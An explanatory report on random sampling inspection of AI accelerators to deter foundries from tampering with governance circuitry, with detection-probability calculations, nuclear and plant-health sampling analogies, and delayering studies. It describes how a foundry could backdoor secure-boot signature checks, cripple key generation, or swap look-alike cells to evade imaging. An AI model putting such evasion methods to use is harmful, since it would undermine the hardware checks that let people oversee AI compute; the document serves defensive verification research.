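# Random sampling inspection as a deterrent against tampering in fabricated AI chips

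## What a foundry could change in an AI chip, and why only a sample can be checked

Random sampling inspection is a proposed safeguard for accelerators, the processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Governments that want to limit or monitor this work, at home or under a treaty, may one day rely on circuits in or beside the accelerator that enforce rules on its use or provide proof that its owner followed them. The chip's manufacturer could weaken those circuits, for its own gain or on the orders of the state where it operates. Under the proposal, inspectors would take a small random sample of the finished chips, remove their layers one at a time under a microscope, compare what they see with the approved design, and report any deliberate difference to an authority that can punish the manufacturer. Most chips would leave the factory unopened, so the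 safeguard relies on deterrence to protect them. A manufacturer that cannot tell which chips the inspectors will pick, and that would lose a great deal if they found tampering, may decide not to tamper with any.

### From drawing to data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators, has no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes its leading accelerators. The designer's engineers first describe the chip's logic in a specialised programming language. Software converts the description into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections, and then into a layout, which fixes the shape of every wire and transistor on every layer. Other firms usually supply some blocks of the design ready-made.

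The foundry turns the layout into masks, patterned plates used to print the circuit layers onto wafers. A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips, and wafers move through the factory in groups called lots. Each wafer is then cut into single chips (dicing), and each chip is joined to its memory and outside connections (packaging). The buyers are mostly data-centre operators. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) put the number of plants worldwide that could print circuits fine enough for AI chips at fewer than two dozen. Packaging is less concentrated, so Shavit wanted secure and verifiable transport for wafers and single chips at every step.

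A deliberate change, which engineers call a hardware Trojan, can enter at any of these stages. A tampered chip is one whose circuitry someone has deliberately made to differ from the approved design. *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for checking chip designs, describes a small Trojan in a purchased encryption block. Three particular bytes in a row activate it, and it then leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Because this Trojan is in the design itself, an inspector who compared a faithfully made chip with the design would find no difference.

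*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats an untrustworthy designer as a harder case than an untrustworthy manufacturer, because inspectors then need to know both that the manufactured chip matches the claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. Inspectors can determine whether chips match the design by sampling them, but to find a backdoor in the design they have to review the design itself. That review should happen before anyone adopts it as the reference design, the approved layout against which inspectors compare a sampled chip.

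A foundry can first tamper with a chip when it receives the layout. It could edit the layout before making the masks, and every wafer exposed through an altered mask would then carry the change. It could also keep a second mask for selected lots, or adjust a processing step on a few wafers. During packaging, someone could swap in a different chip or add a component. The factory also installs some of what makes a chip secure. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers often burn a chip's first firmware (its lowest-level software) into it permanently, so later updates can't change it.

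### Two circuits worth attacking

Governance circuitry means the parts of a chip meant to enforce, record or prove compliance with rules on its use. Secure boot, which chipmakers already sell for ordinary security reasons, could serve as one such part. When the chip powers up, fixed code checks the firmware's cryptographic signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection also checks the version number, so that an owner cannot reinstall an old release with known vulnerabilities. If the approved firmware recorded what the chip computed, or halted a chip without a current licence, secure boot would stop the owner from replacing it with firmware that did neither.

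*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. A foundry could achieve the same result by adding a small circuit to the chip that makes the check pass whenever the firmware contains a secret number. The chip would still reject every other forgery, but an owner who knew the number could run firmware that kept no records and identified itself as the approved version.

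The other example, the guarantee processor, is a separate security chip that checks what the accelerator does and can restrict it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing it between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In this proposal, known as flexHEG, the processor could read, block or encrypt whatever goes in and out of the accelerator. Its firmware would be open source, and updates would need signatures from an agreed number of authorised parties, so that no government could change the rules alone.

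Weakening this chip would undo much of that. If its private signing key leaked, somebody could produce false certificates of compliance on any computer. If its signature check had a hidden exception, one party could install an update without the others. A hidden switch might also let a foreign state disable the owner's accelerators or spy on them, so a buyer has reason to distrust the foundry even without a treaty. Petrie and Aarne list the absence of such backdoors among their design goals.

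The number of chips a cheater must tamper with depends on the rule they want to break. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised devices. They estimate that a few would be enough for small violations of rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model, and that a single one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the controlled system. Random sampling is much more likely to detect tampering when thousands of chips are compromised than when only one is.

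### Why factory tests miss a Trojan

Manufacturers already test every chip for accidental faults, such as a broken wire or a dead transistor, by applying prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a working chip. Somebody who adds a Trojan can choose a trigger that these tests will not hit. The three-byte trigger in *VeriChat* is weak because there are only about 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences. A tester who fed the block a million random bytes a second would hit the right one in about 17 seconds on average. With a sixteen-byte trigger, a tester making a billion attempts a second would need about 10²² years.

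Some changes need no trigger. For example, the foundry could fix most of the bits that feed a chip's random number generator, so that the chip can only create about four billion different secret keys. Anyone who knew about the change could then try every key on an ordinary computer. The chip would still pass a functional test, and because chips normally scramble these bits before use, the output could also pass the usual statistical tests.

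The remaining option is to inspect the circuit itself. The most thorough method is delayering, in which a laboratory removes the chip's layers and photographs each with an electron microscope. Analysts then compare the images with the layout or use them to reconstruct the circuit. Baker and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry already does this to investigate failures and to support lawsuits over copied designs. The work is slow because modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. It also destroys the chip, so only a sample of the chips can be checked this way if the rest are to be sold.

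So inspectors have to examine a sample of chips and draw a conclusion about the rest. That inference holds only if the foundry could not predict or influence which chips were picked, and if the chips the laboratory examines are the same ones.

### Tampering by the owner is a separate problem

A chip that leaves the factory with working safeguards can still lose them later. Aarne and Petrie distinguish compromise during manufacture from tampering by an owner, who might divert devices to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or do so quietly inside a known one. They propose countering owners with tamper-resistant enclosures, cameras, a registry of who holds each device, and random visits to check that registered devices are still in place and intact.

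Tampering by an owner and tampering by a foundry also leave different physical evidence. Shavit argues that most attacks by an owner damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially with tamper-evident packaging. An inspector can look for the damage and hand the chip back. A foundry's change leaves no scratches or broken seals because the altered circuit was there from the start, so only a comparison with the reference design would reveal it. A clean result from sampling at the factory doesn't show what a buyer later did with the other chips.

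### How the proposal took shape

Early work dealt mainly with cheating by chip owners. Shavit wanted inspectors to verify limits on large training runs by examining a random sample of the chips a company or state already held, either on site or at a neutral location. The inspector would match the serial number, read the chip's activity log, and check that nobody had interfered with the logging. Shavit assumed a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to go undetected. He estimated that covering training runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed. This assumes each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is plausible for reading logs but much less so for delayering. Shavit recognised that a state might corrupt chips in the supply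 chain and recommended open-source security components as a partial answer, but left a full solution out of scope.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sketched random "tampering detection inspections", modelled on nuclear practice, at data centres, storage sites and, soon after production, chip factories. Baker also considered inspecting the chip-making machines themselves, but thought this might be harder, more disruptive and more threatening to trade secrets. Baker did not specify how an inspector would recognise a tampered chip. In the flexHEG interim report of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought that "random inspections and other measures" could probably secure the supply chain, but did not go into detail.

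Proposals to compare sampled chips with a design soon followed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips from the factory implement them. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne proposed publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. As an alternative that needs no scans, they suggested fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and using the result that at least two agree on. In July 2025 a group led by the same Baker proposed authenticating hardware by delayering, scanning and verifying the circuits of a random sample. They marked all three steps as technically ambitious and listed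 matching a scanned layout to a design as an open research problem.

### Sampling as one layer among several

The fullest scheme is the one by Aarne and Petrie, who would surround the production of guarantee processors with these measures:

- Machines in the factory would need authorisation from an international representative before they could produce any other design.
- A party other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and a random draw would decide which testing facility received the output of each production line.
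- Cameras and resident observers, perhaps one for each major bloc, would watch the plants, which would also restrict access and check the backgrounds of their staff.
- Chips and components would travel between plants in tamper-evident packaging.
- Inspectors would take a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand, for much more extensive testing.
- Each customer would receive a random assortment of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy up a compromised batch.
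- Independent security researchers could obtain randomly selected devices and try to break them.

Inspectors would first run each sampled device through a wide range of unexpected inputs, then trigger its self-disabling mechanism to see whether it works, and finally image the chip in detail. Because imaging is expensive, they might image only part of the sample. Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to subvert several machines unnoticed, add the backdoor to particular batches, rig the random draw so that those batches reached a complicit testing facility, and still escape the sample or fool the imaging. They call these layers of defense largely independent and the whole attack extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips.

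That seems right for an outsider or a few bribed employees, but less clearly so when the tamperer is the state that hosts the factory, since it could pressure the plant's managers, its guards and any testing facility on its territory all at once. The routine test of every chip also shares the weakness of any functional test, and shuffling devices among customers disrupts the targeting of a Trojan without revealing it. Imaging the sample is the only listed measure that directly compares the finished circuit with the approved one, so it matters more than its place in the list suggests.

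The scheme also works better for a guarantee processor, which can be small, simple and open source, than for secure boot on an accelerator, which is part of a proprietary chip with tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could save time by scanning only the security block, but they warn that a published security block might be a decoy that isn't functionally connected to the rest of the chip. To rule that out, inspectors would have to trace the block's connections into the part of the chip that the designer least wants outsiders to see.

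### Who would inspect

The designer is the most obvious inspector because it already holds the reference design and has a commercial interest in getting what it ordered. A domestic regulator that trusts the designer would accept its findings, but a rival state would not. Baker and colleagues plan for a government getting designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to collude against the inspecting side. A large buyer has a strong motive to look for hidden switches but usually has no design to compare the chips with. A rival state has the strongest motive, but it would need the designer to disclose secrets to a competitor's government.

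An international body is the usual compromise. Aarne and Petrie would let such a body oversee production with staff or monitors from its member states, or let each major state check independently, or both. Scher and Thiergart imagine a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security so that chip designs do not leak.

Proposals from 2026 have made only a little progress on the question of tampering at the factory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that monitors have already located the vast majority of chips and discusses how to check what those chips are doing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest level aims at "treaty-grade" confirmation and the detection of active deception, and requires auditors to understand the company's computing hardware fully. Ansari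 (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this standard to IAEA verification.

Proposals for sampling new chips describe what could or should happen, and guarantee processors do not yet have a production line to sample. Ansari says on-chip metering of computation, including the guarantee-processor version, still requires research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and a further four years to deploy it widely. Secure boot is further along, and Baker and colleagues name Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the designers that have built or announced security systems that include it. Inspectors could in principle start with those chips now, if the designers were willing to hand over the layouts.

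## How sample size sets the chance of catching a tampered chip

Suppose a foundry makes N accelerators and tampers with K of them. Inspectors pick s chips at random, so the sampling rate r is s/N. Assume for now that they recognise a tampered chip whenever they examine one. The detection probability D is then the chance that the sample contains at least one tampered chip. D is easiest to calculate as one minus the chance that the sample contains none.

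### A separate draw for each chip

In the simplest scheme, a random draw decides the fate of each finished chip separately. It goes to the laboratory with probability r and to a customer with probability 1 − r. One tampered chip therefore escapes with probability 1 − r. Because the draws are independent, two escape with probability (1 − r)², and all K escape with probability (1 − r)^K. So:

D = 1 − (1 − r)^K

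Aarne and Petrie apply their one-in-a-thousand rate to a case of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance that all of them escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catching at least one. In the footnote containing this calculation, they mislabel 1 − (1 − p)^n as the probability that the sample contains none of the compromised chips, when it is the probability that the sample contains at least one. The 63% is correct, and they correctly interpret it as the chance of getting caught.

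Inspectors often miss tampering even when the sample contains one tampered chip on average, because some samples contain two or three and others contain none. When r is small, D is very close to 1 − e^(−rK), so it depends almost entirely on rK, the average number of tampered chips in the sample. An average of 0.7 gives a 50% chance of detection, and an average of 3 gives 95%.

| Tampered chips (K) | Average number in a 1-in-1,000 sample | Detection probability (D) |
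|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If inspectors sampled one chip in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, they would have the same chance of detecting tampering with about a tenth as many tampered chips. The chance would be 63% with 100 tampered chips and 95% with 300. For a production run of a million, inspectors would destroy 10,000 chips instead of 1,000.

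### A sample of fixed size

Inspectors with a laboratory budget are more likely to fix the number of chips they examine, which means the draws are not quite independent. If an inspector examines three chips out of ten, and two of the ten have been tampered with, the first tampered chip escapes with probability 7/10. If it does, the three chips in the sample all come from the other nine, so the second escapes with probability 6/9. Both escape with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%, so D, the chance of catching at least one, is 53%. The formula for independent draws gives 51%.

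In general, the chance of missing every tampered chip is the number of samples made up only of honest chips, divided by the number of all possible samples:

D = 1 − C(N − K, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. It always gives a slightly higher D than the simple formula when there are two or more tampered chips, because if one of them is not sampled, the same number of chips must be drawn from those that remain, which makes each of the others more likely to be picked. The difference rarely matters at the scale of chip production. With 1,000 tampered chips in a million and a sample of 1,000, the two results differ by about 0.02 percentage points. Even in a consignment of 10,000 chips, with 1,000 tampered chips and a sample of only ten, the exact figure is 65% and the simple formula gives 63%.

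### When the size of production matters

Inspectors who find nothing wrong in a sample want to know what they can conclude about the other chips. Plant-health inspectors face the same problem with shipments of fruit and timber, and the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) gives them tables for it. (The IPPC is the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty with more than 180 parties.)

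Suppose that 1% of the chips in a very large shipment have been tampered with. Each chip drawn at random is clean with probability 0.99, so s chips are all clean with probability 0.99^s, which falls below 5% at s = 299. An inspector who examines 299 chips and finds no tampering can rule out a tampered share of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a share of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 chips. For 99% confidence, the inspector needs 459 chips to rule out 1% and 4,603 to rule out 0.1%.

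The size of the shipment hardly affects this once it is large. The IPPC's exact figures for 95% confidence level off quickly:

| Units in the shipment | Sample to rule out a 1% share | Sample to rule out a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 200,000 or more | 298 | 2,972 |

The International Plant Protection Convention warns against always sampling a fixed percentage, because the chance of finding a pest then depends on the size of the shipment. If 10% of the units carry a pest, a 2% sample will reveal it 19% of the time in a shipment of 100, 88% of the time in a shipment of 1,000, and almost always in a shipment of 3,000. A one-in-a-thousand rule for chips would have the same weakness if inspectors applied it to single consignments. They would take ten chips from a consignment of 10,000, and if 1% of the consignment had been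 tampered with, they would miss it about nine times in ten.

All this assumes that the tampered *share* stays the same as production grows. An attacker probably cares more about the *number* of tampered chips, since a job that needs 1,000 accelerators needs that many regardless of how many the foundry makes. If the number stays fixed, higher production makes tampering harder to catch. A sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of 1,000 tampered chips if the foundry made a million, but only a 26% chance if it made ten million. The IPPC recognises the same problem with pests, since a 1% infestation means ten infested units in a shipment of 1,000 but a hundred in a shipment of 10,000. It suggests adjusting the detectable share to the size of the shipment. Chip inspectors would do better to start from the number of tampered chips that could do harm and increase the sample in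 proportion to production.

A clean sample of 299 chips gives 95% confidence in the sense that, if 1% or more of the production run had been bad, a sample of that size would have contained a bad chip at least 95 times in 100. It doesn't mean that the run is 95% likely to be free of tampering. Sampling misses smaller shares of bad chips fairly often. If five chips in every thousand had a Trojan, a sample of 299 would come back clean about 22% of the time.

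### The nuclear inspectors' formula

The IAEA has used a simple version of this arithmetic for decades. Inspectors first decide what chance of missing the violation they can accept, written β. Setting (1 − s/N)^K equal to β and solving for s gives:

s ≈ N(1 − β^(1/K))

They round the result up. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) gives this as the basic formula for the number of items to verify and describes it as an approximation to the hypergeometric model. K is the quantity of nuclear material that inspectors must not miss, divided by the average quantity in one item.

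The IAEA (1982) gives an example in a technical manual for its inspectors. A fuel plant holds 12,000 items of feed material, each containing 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing the loss of 1,500 kg, so β is 0.05. A thief would have to empty at least 75 items to take that much, so K is 75 and the formula gives a sample of 470. The manual's closer approximation, s ≈ ½(1 − β^(1/K))(2N − K + 1), gives 469. Krieger and Burr checked the simple formula for the IAEA in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* and found that calculating from the exact probability reduces the sample by at most three in all cases relevant to safeguards.

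For a production run of a million chips, the formula gives the following sample sizes, rounded to three significant figures. The columns are the levels the IAEA commonly uses, which it calls low, medium and high.

| Tampered chips (K) | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 67,000 | 206,000 |
| 100 | 2,230 | 6,910 | 22,800 |
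| 1,000 | 224 | 693 | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 70 | 231 |

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors confirm "a small number" of randomly selected chips. This is reasonable if the attacker needs 10,000 tampered chips, but no small sample is enough if the attacker needs only ten. If only one chip has been tampered with, inspectors would have to destroy nine-tenths of the output to have a 90% chance of catching it.

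A bomb takes a known minimum quantity of material, so if each item holds only a little of it, nuclear inspectors know that K, the number of items tampered with, can't be very small. Chips have no comparable minimum, so inspectors have to set K by judging what the attacker wants to do.

### Tampered chips that inspectors fail to recognise

So far the laboratory has recognised every tampered chip it received. In practice it will recognise one only with some probability q, the sensitivity of the inspection. To be caught, a tampered chip must first enter the sample and then be recognised, which happens with probability r × q. Putting this in place of r gives:

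D = 1 − (1 − rq)^K

The IAEA makes the same distinction between a selection probability and an identification probability, and warns that a sample sized for 90% detection delivers less if the measurement sometimes fails. The IPPC calls sensitivity "efficacy of detection" and tells inspectors not to assume that it is 100%, since people make mistakes and some infected plants show no symptoms. For a large shipment with a share p of bad units, the required sample is ln β / ln(1 − pq). Its tables give these sizes for 95% confidence:

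| Sensitivity (q) | Sample to rule out a 1% share | Sample to rule out a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

If the test's sensitivity halves, the sample has to double to keep the same chance of catching a tampered chip. Testing more chips can therefore make up for lower sensitivity, but this is expensive when the laboratory destroys each accelerator it tests.

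This is true only if the failures are independent, so that a Trojan missed in one chip might still be noticed in the next. Independence seems plausible if the cause is a tired analyst or a blurred image. It's much less plausible if the method cannot see the Trojan at all, because the foundry would presumably put the same change in every tampered chip. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the laboratory's method can reveal this kind of change, and that if it can, it always does. With 3,000 tampered chips and one chip in a thousand sampled, D is half of 95%, or about 48%. If instead the laboratory had an independent 50% chance with each tampered chip it sampled, D would be 78%. Sampling more chips would raise the second figure towards 100%, but the first could never exceed 50%.

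A single average for sensitivity can mislead inspectors, because they need to know which kinds of change their method misses. They can learn this only from measurements on real chips.

### Imaging only part of the sample

Inspectors could save money by imaging only a tenth of the sample, as Aarne and Petrie would allow, and testing only the behaviour of the rest. For tampering that only imaging would reveal, this lowers the effective sampling rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips falls from 63% to 9.5%. The foundry would have to tamper with 10,000 chips to face a 63% risk again.

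The cheaper tests help only to the extent that they can detect tampering themselves. If they detected a fifth of tampered chips, and imaging a tenth of the sample caught a tenth of the rest, sensitivity would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 and D would be 24%. But a foundry can choose a trigger that behavioural tests won't activate, so it's safer to count only the imaged chips.

Dividing a sample between cheap and expensive tests works better for nuclear material. The IAEA uses "nested" sampling plans, which divide the sample among two or three methods and keep the most precise measurements to a minimum. At the fuel plant with 12,000 items, if the cheap test detects a theft only when more than a fifth of an item's uranium is missing, a thief can take at most 4 kg from each item and still pass. Collecting 1,500 kg therefore means taking uranium from at least 375 items. With that many falsified items,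 the IAEA calculates that 96 precise measurements are enough for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with the 470 cheap tests needed against a thief who empties whole items.

Nuclear inspectors can economise by using their most sensitive tests on fewer items, because a subtler theft requires more falsified items. A subtler Trojan doesn't require more tampered chips, since a hidden exception in the signature check is just as useful to the attacker whether a behavioural test could find it or only an electron microscope could. Imaging only a subset of the chips still saves money, but K, the number of tampered chips, doesn't rise to offset the smaller sample.

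### Splitting the tampering across plants and years

Spreading tampered chips over several plants or product lines does not lower a foundry's risk of being caught if inspectors sample each of them at the same rate r. With K₁ tampered chips at one plant and K₂ at another, the probability that both groups escape detection is (1 − r)^K₁ × (1 − r)^K₂, the same as for K₁ + K₂ chips at one plant.

The IAEA manual reaches the same conclusion for nuclear plants. It divides a plant's material into seven categories and sizes each sample to give inspectors a 95% chance of noticing the loss of the full 1,500 kg from that category alone. It then tests three ways of splitting the theft across categories. The chance of missing the theft in a single category can be high, 64% in one case, but the chance of missing it in every category stays between 4.3% and 4.9%. The manual also treats the problem as a game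 in which the inspector prepares for the thief's best choice. The resulting sample sizes are almost identical, for example 479 instead of 470 for the feed material.

The chance of detection also accumulates over the years. If a foundry tampers with 100 chips a year and one chip in a thousand is sampled, it has a 9.5% chance of being caught each year. That chance rises to 39% over five years, 63% over ten and 95% over thirty. If the yearly chance is 20%, which is the IAEA's "low" level of detection probability, it reaches 67% after five years and 89% after ten. A low sampling rate may therefore deter a foundry that needs to keep tampering, if the foundry expects to stay in business and the penalty is severe.

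If a foundry needs only one tampered batch, inspections after that batch has passed the sampling stage won't catch it, because they sample only later production. More years of sampling also don't help if the laboratory's method can't detect the change. Even when repeated sampling does raise the chance of detection, the customer may have used the tampered chips for years before inspectors find one.

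### How many chips an attacker needs

The effect of a backdoor depends on what the hardware is protecting. Petrie and Aarne consider four uses of guarantee processors: domestic oversight, verifying a treaty, enforcing a treaty, and protecting a developer's AI system from theft. They expect each kind of attack to vary widely in plausibility and impact across these uses.

Aarne and Petrie think that smuggling out a powerful model may take only one tampered device. If so, sampling one chip in a thousand gives a 0.1% chance of detecting it, which is almost no protection. With ten tampered devices, which might support a small violation of rules on fine-tuning or deployment, the chance is about 1%. No affordable sampling rate would raise these chances much, so protection would have to come from the other measures Aarne and Petrie propose.

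A forbidden training run is a better target for sampling because it ties up so many chips. Shavit calculated how many H100s, the Nvidia accelerators that were then new, it would take to complete various training runs in a year if they worked at full speed throughout. If the foundry had tampered with all the chips in the run, and inspectors had sampled one chip in a thousand at the factory, the chances of detection would be:

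| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for one year | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 10 | 1.0% |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 7.9% |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 10²⁵ | 314 | 27% |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 98% |
| Projected model with 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | almost 100% |

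Real training runs never use chips at full capacity, so an attacker would need more of them than this and would face a somewhat higher risk of detection. The attacker can lower this risk by training more slowly. Finishing the run of 10²⁵ operations in a month would take about 3,800 H100s and give a 98% chance of detection, while spreading it over a year cuts that to 27%. Faster chips also lower the risk. With a chip three times as fast as the H100, the year-long run needs only about 106 accelerators and the chance of detection falls to 10%. A sampling rate that deters a given training run today will gradually stop deterring it unless inspectors raise the rate as chips improve.

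### Shavit's estimate for chips already in use

Shavit's 2023 estimate of the number of inspections uses almost the same mathematics but answers a different question. His inspectors repeatedly examine chips in data centres, looking for "snapshots", stored fingerprints of the model that the chip was training at random moments. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

s = [ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − wK/N)] × (Tₘ/T)

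N is the number of chips the owner has, and K is the smallest number that could finish the run in T days, which is the run's total operations divided by the number one chip can perform in that time. Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days. The chance w that a chip has logged at least one snapshot during that period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ), where f is the average number of snapshots a day. This chance serves as the sensitivity. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, w is 95%. The last factor, Tₘ/T, reduces the sample because a long run spans several periods and inspectors have another chance to detect the run in each.

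For example, an owner of 1,000 H100s who trained GPT-3 over a year would need ten of them, or 1% of the stock. For a 90% chance of catching at least one, inspectors would have to examine about 240 chips over the year. Shavit's own table, also for 90% detection, gives 243:

| Training run | Inspections a year, owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips | Owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
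| GPT-3 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion parameters | – | – | 58 |

A dash marks an owner with too few chips for the run. Across each row, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the owner's stock, because the run requires the same number of chips whoever owns them. Shavit's worldwide figure of 232,000 inspections a year uses the same calculation as the 77,200 in the table. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, so the forbidden run would use a third as many chips and take three times as many inspections to find.

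Shavit also checked whether an owner could evade inspection by using fewer chips for longer. A run that takes twice as long needs half as many chips, but inspectors get twice as many chances to find one. The two effects almost cancel, so even making the run a hundred times longer reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, since the total number of snapshots stays the same. But if owners collude and each contributes a few chips, an audit of one owner will probably miss the run, so Shavit would have inspectors treat all owners as one and sample from the whole world's stock.

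Sampling at the factory does not protect against a patient attacker the way repeated sampling does, because each chip passes through the factory only once. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of 106 tampered chips among ten million, inspectors would have to destroy about 215,000 chips, or one in every 47. Reading logs in data centres would cost far less per chip, but it would not reveal a foundry's Trojan that stopped the chip from logging snapshots.

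Baker and colleagues have since proposed checking the locations and owners of random samples of AI chips, from manufacture to destruction, to make sure nobody assembles large numbers of chips into an undeclared cluster. They suggest that users of small quantities could perhaps be exempt. Like Shavit, they rely on the violator needing many chips.

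## What examining one chip can reveal, and what it costs

Inspectors can decide how many chips to sample, but what they learn from each one depends on the laboratory's examination. The examination has a sensitivity q (the share of tampered chips it detects), a false-alarm rate, a price and a delay. Researchers have measured sensitivity and false-alarm rates on real chips, but only on chips that are far smaller than an AI accelerator and have far coarser features.

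### A test on four real chips

The best measurements come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. The study used four research chips made on progressively finer manufacturing processes, from 90 nanometres down to 28, which foundries introduced around 2011. The logic of such a chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple operation. A "red team" introduced ten discrepancies at random positions in each chip by adding four cells and replacing six. A "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

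According to *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a March 2023 press statement from Ruhr University Bochum, Moos had designed the chips himself. Instead of having Trojans manufactured, he altered his design files afterwards so that the untampered chips appeared to deviate from them.

To photograph a chip, the blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back to expose the lowest layer, which holds the cells. They then took several thousand pictures of that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, aligned them with the design file and cut out each cell for comparison.

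| Process | Cells on the chip | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False reports | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

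The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features. It also wrongly flagged 517 unaltered cells out of 3.4 million, 161 of them because of dust or debris. At 28 nanometres, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the researchers expect better results with a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips.

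These figures are for individual cells, but an inspector has to judge the whole chip. This makes detection somewhat easier, because a Trojan may involve several cells and the inspector only needs to notice one. If four replaced cells each had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, all four would escape only 6% of the time. But the 50% comes from six replacements that the red team placed at random, and a foundry would choose its changes more carefully.

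### Cells that look alike

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the published images to see whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. They reduced every cell to the positions of its vias, the small vertical contacts that show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples into one template, which removed most of the dust and noise. Their similarity score for two types is the share of vias that line up when their templates are overlaid. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. Their software flags a cell as suspicious when another type fits it better than the type in the design file.

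With this method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False reports of replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. (The paper's introduction claims a reduction in three of the four cases, but its table shows only two.) The researchers recommend running the old and new methods together, since different image flaws cause errors in each.

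Finding 24 out of 24 changes is encouraging but doesn't prove that the sensitivity is near 100%, because a method that missed 12% of such changes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 24. The test also wasn't blind, since the answers were already public when Dorschel and colleagues developed their method.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that all four cell libraries (the sets of standard cells available to a designer) contain cells with different functions that look the same or nearly the same in the images, so inspectors could miss a swap between them. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library have identical via patterns, as do one pair in the 40-nanometre library and one in the 90-nanometre library. The 65-nanometre library has no exact match but many close ones. To check that this matters, they prepared two complete processor layouts in which substituting a few look-alike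 cells defeated the processor's access controls, though they did not manufacture either layout.

Sharper images of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose vias are in identical positions. Other kinds of imaging can distinguish some of these cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect those methods to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip.

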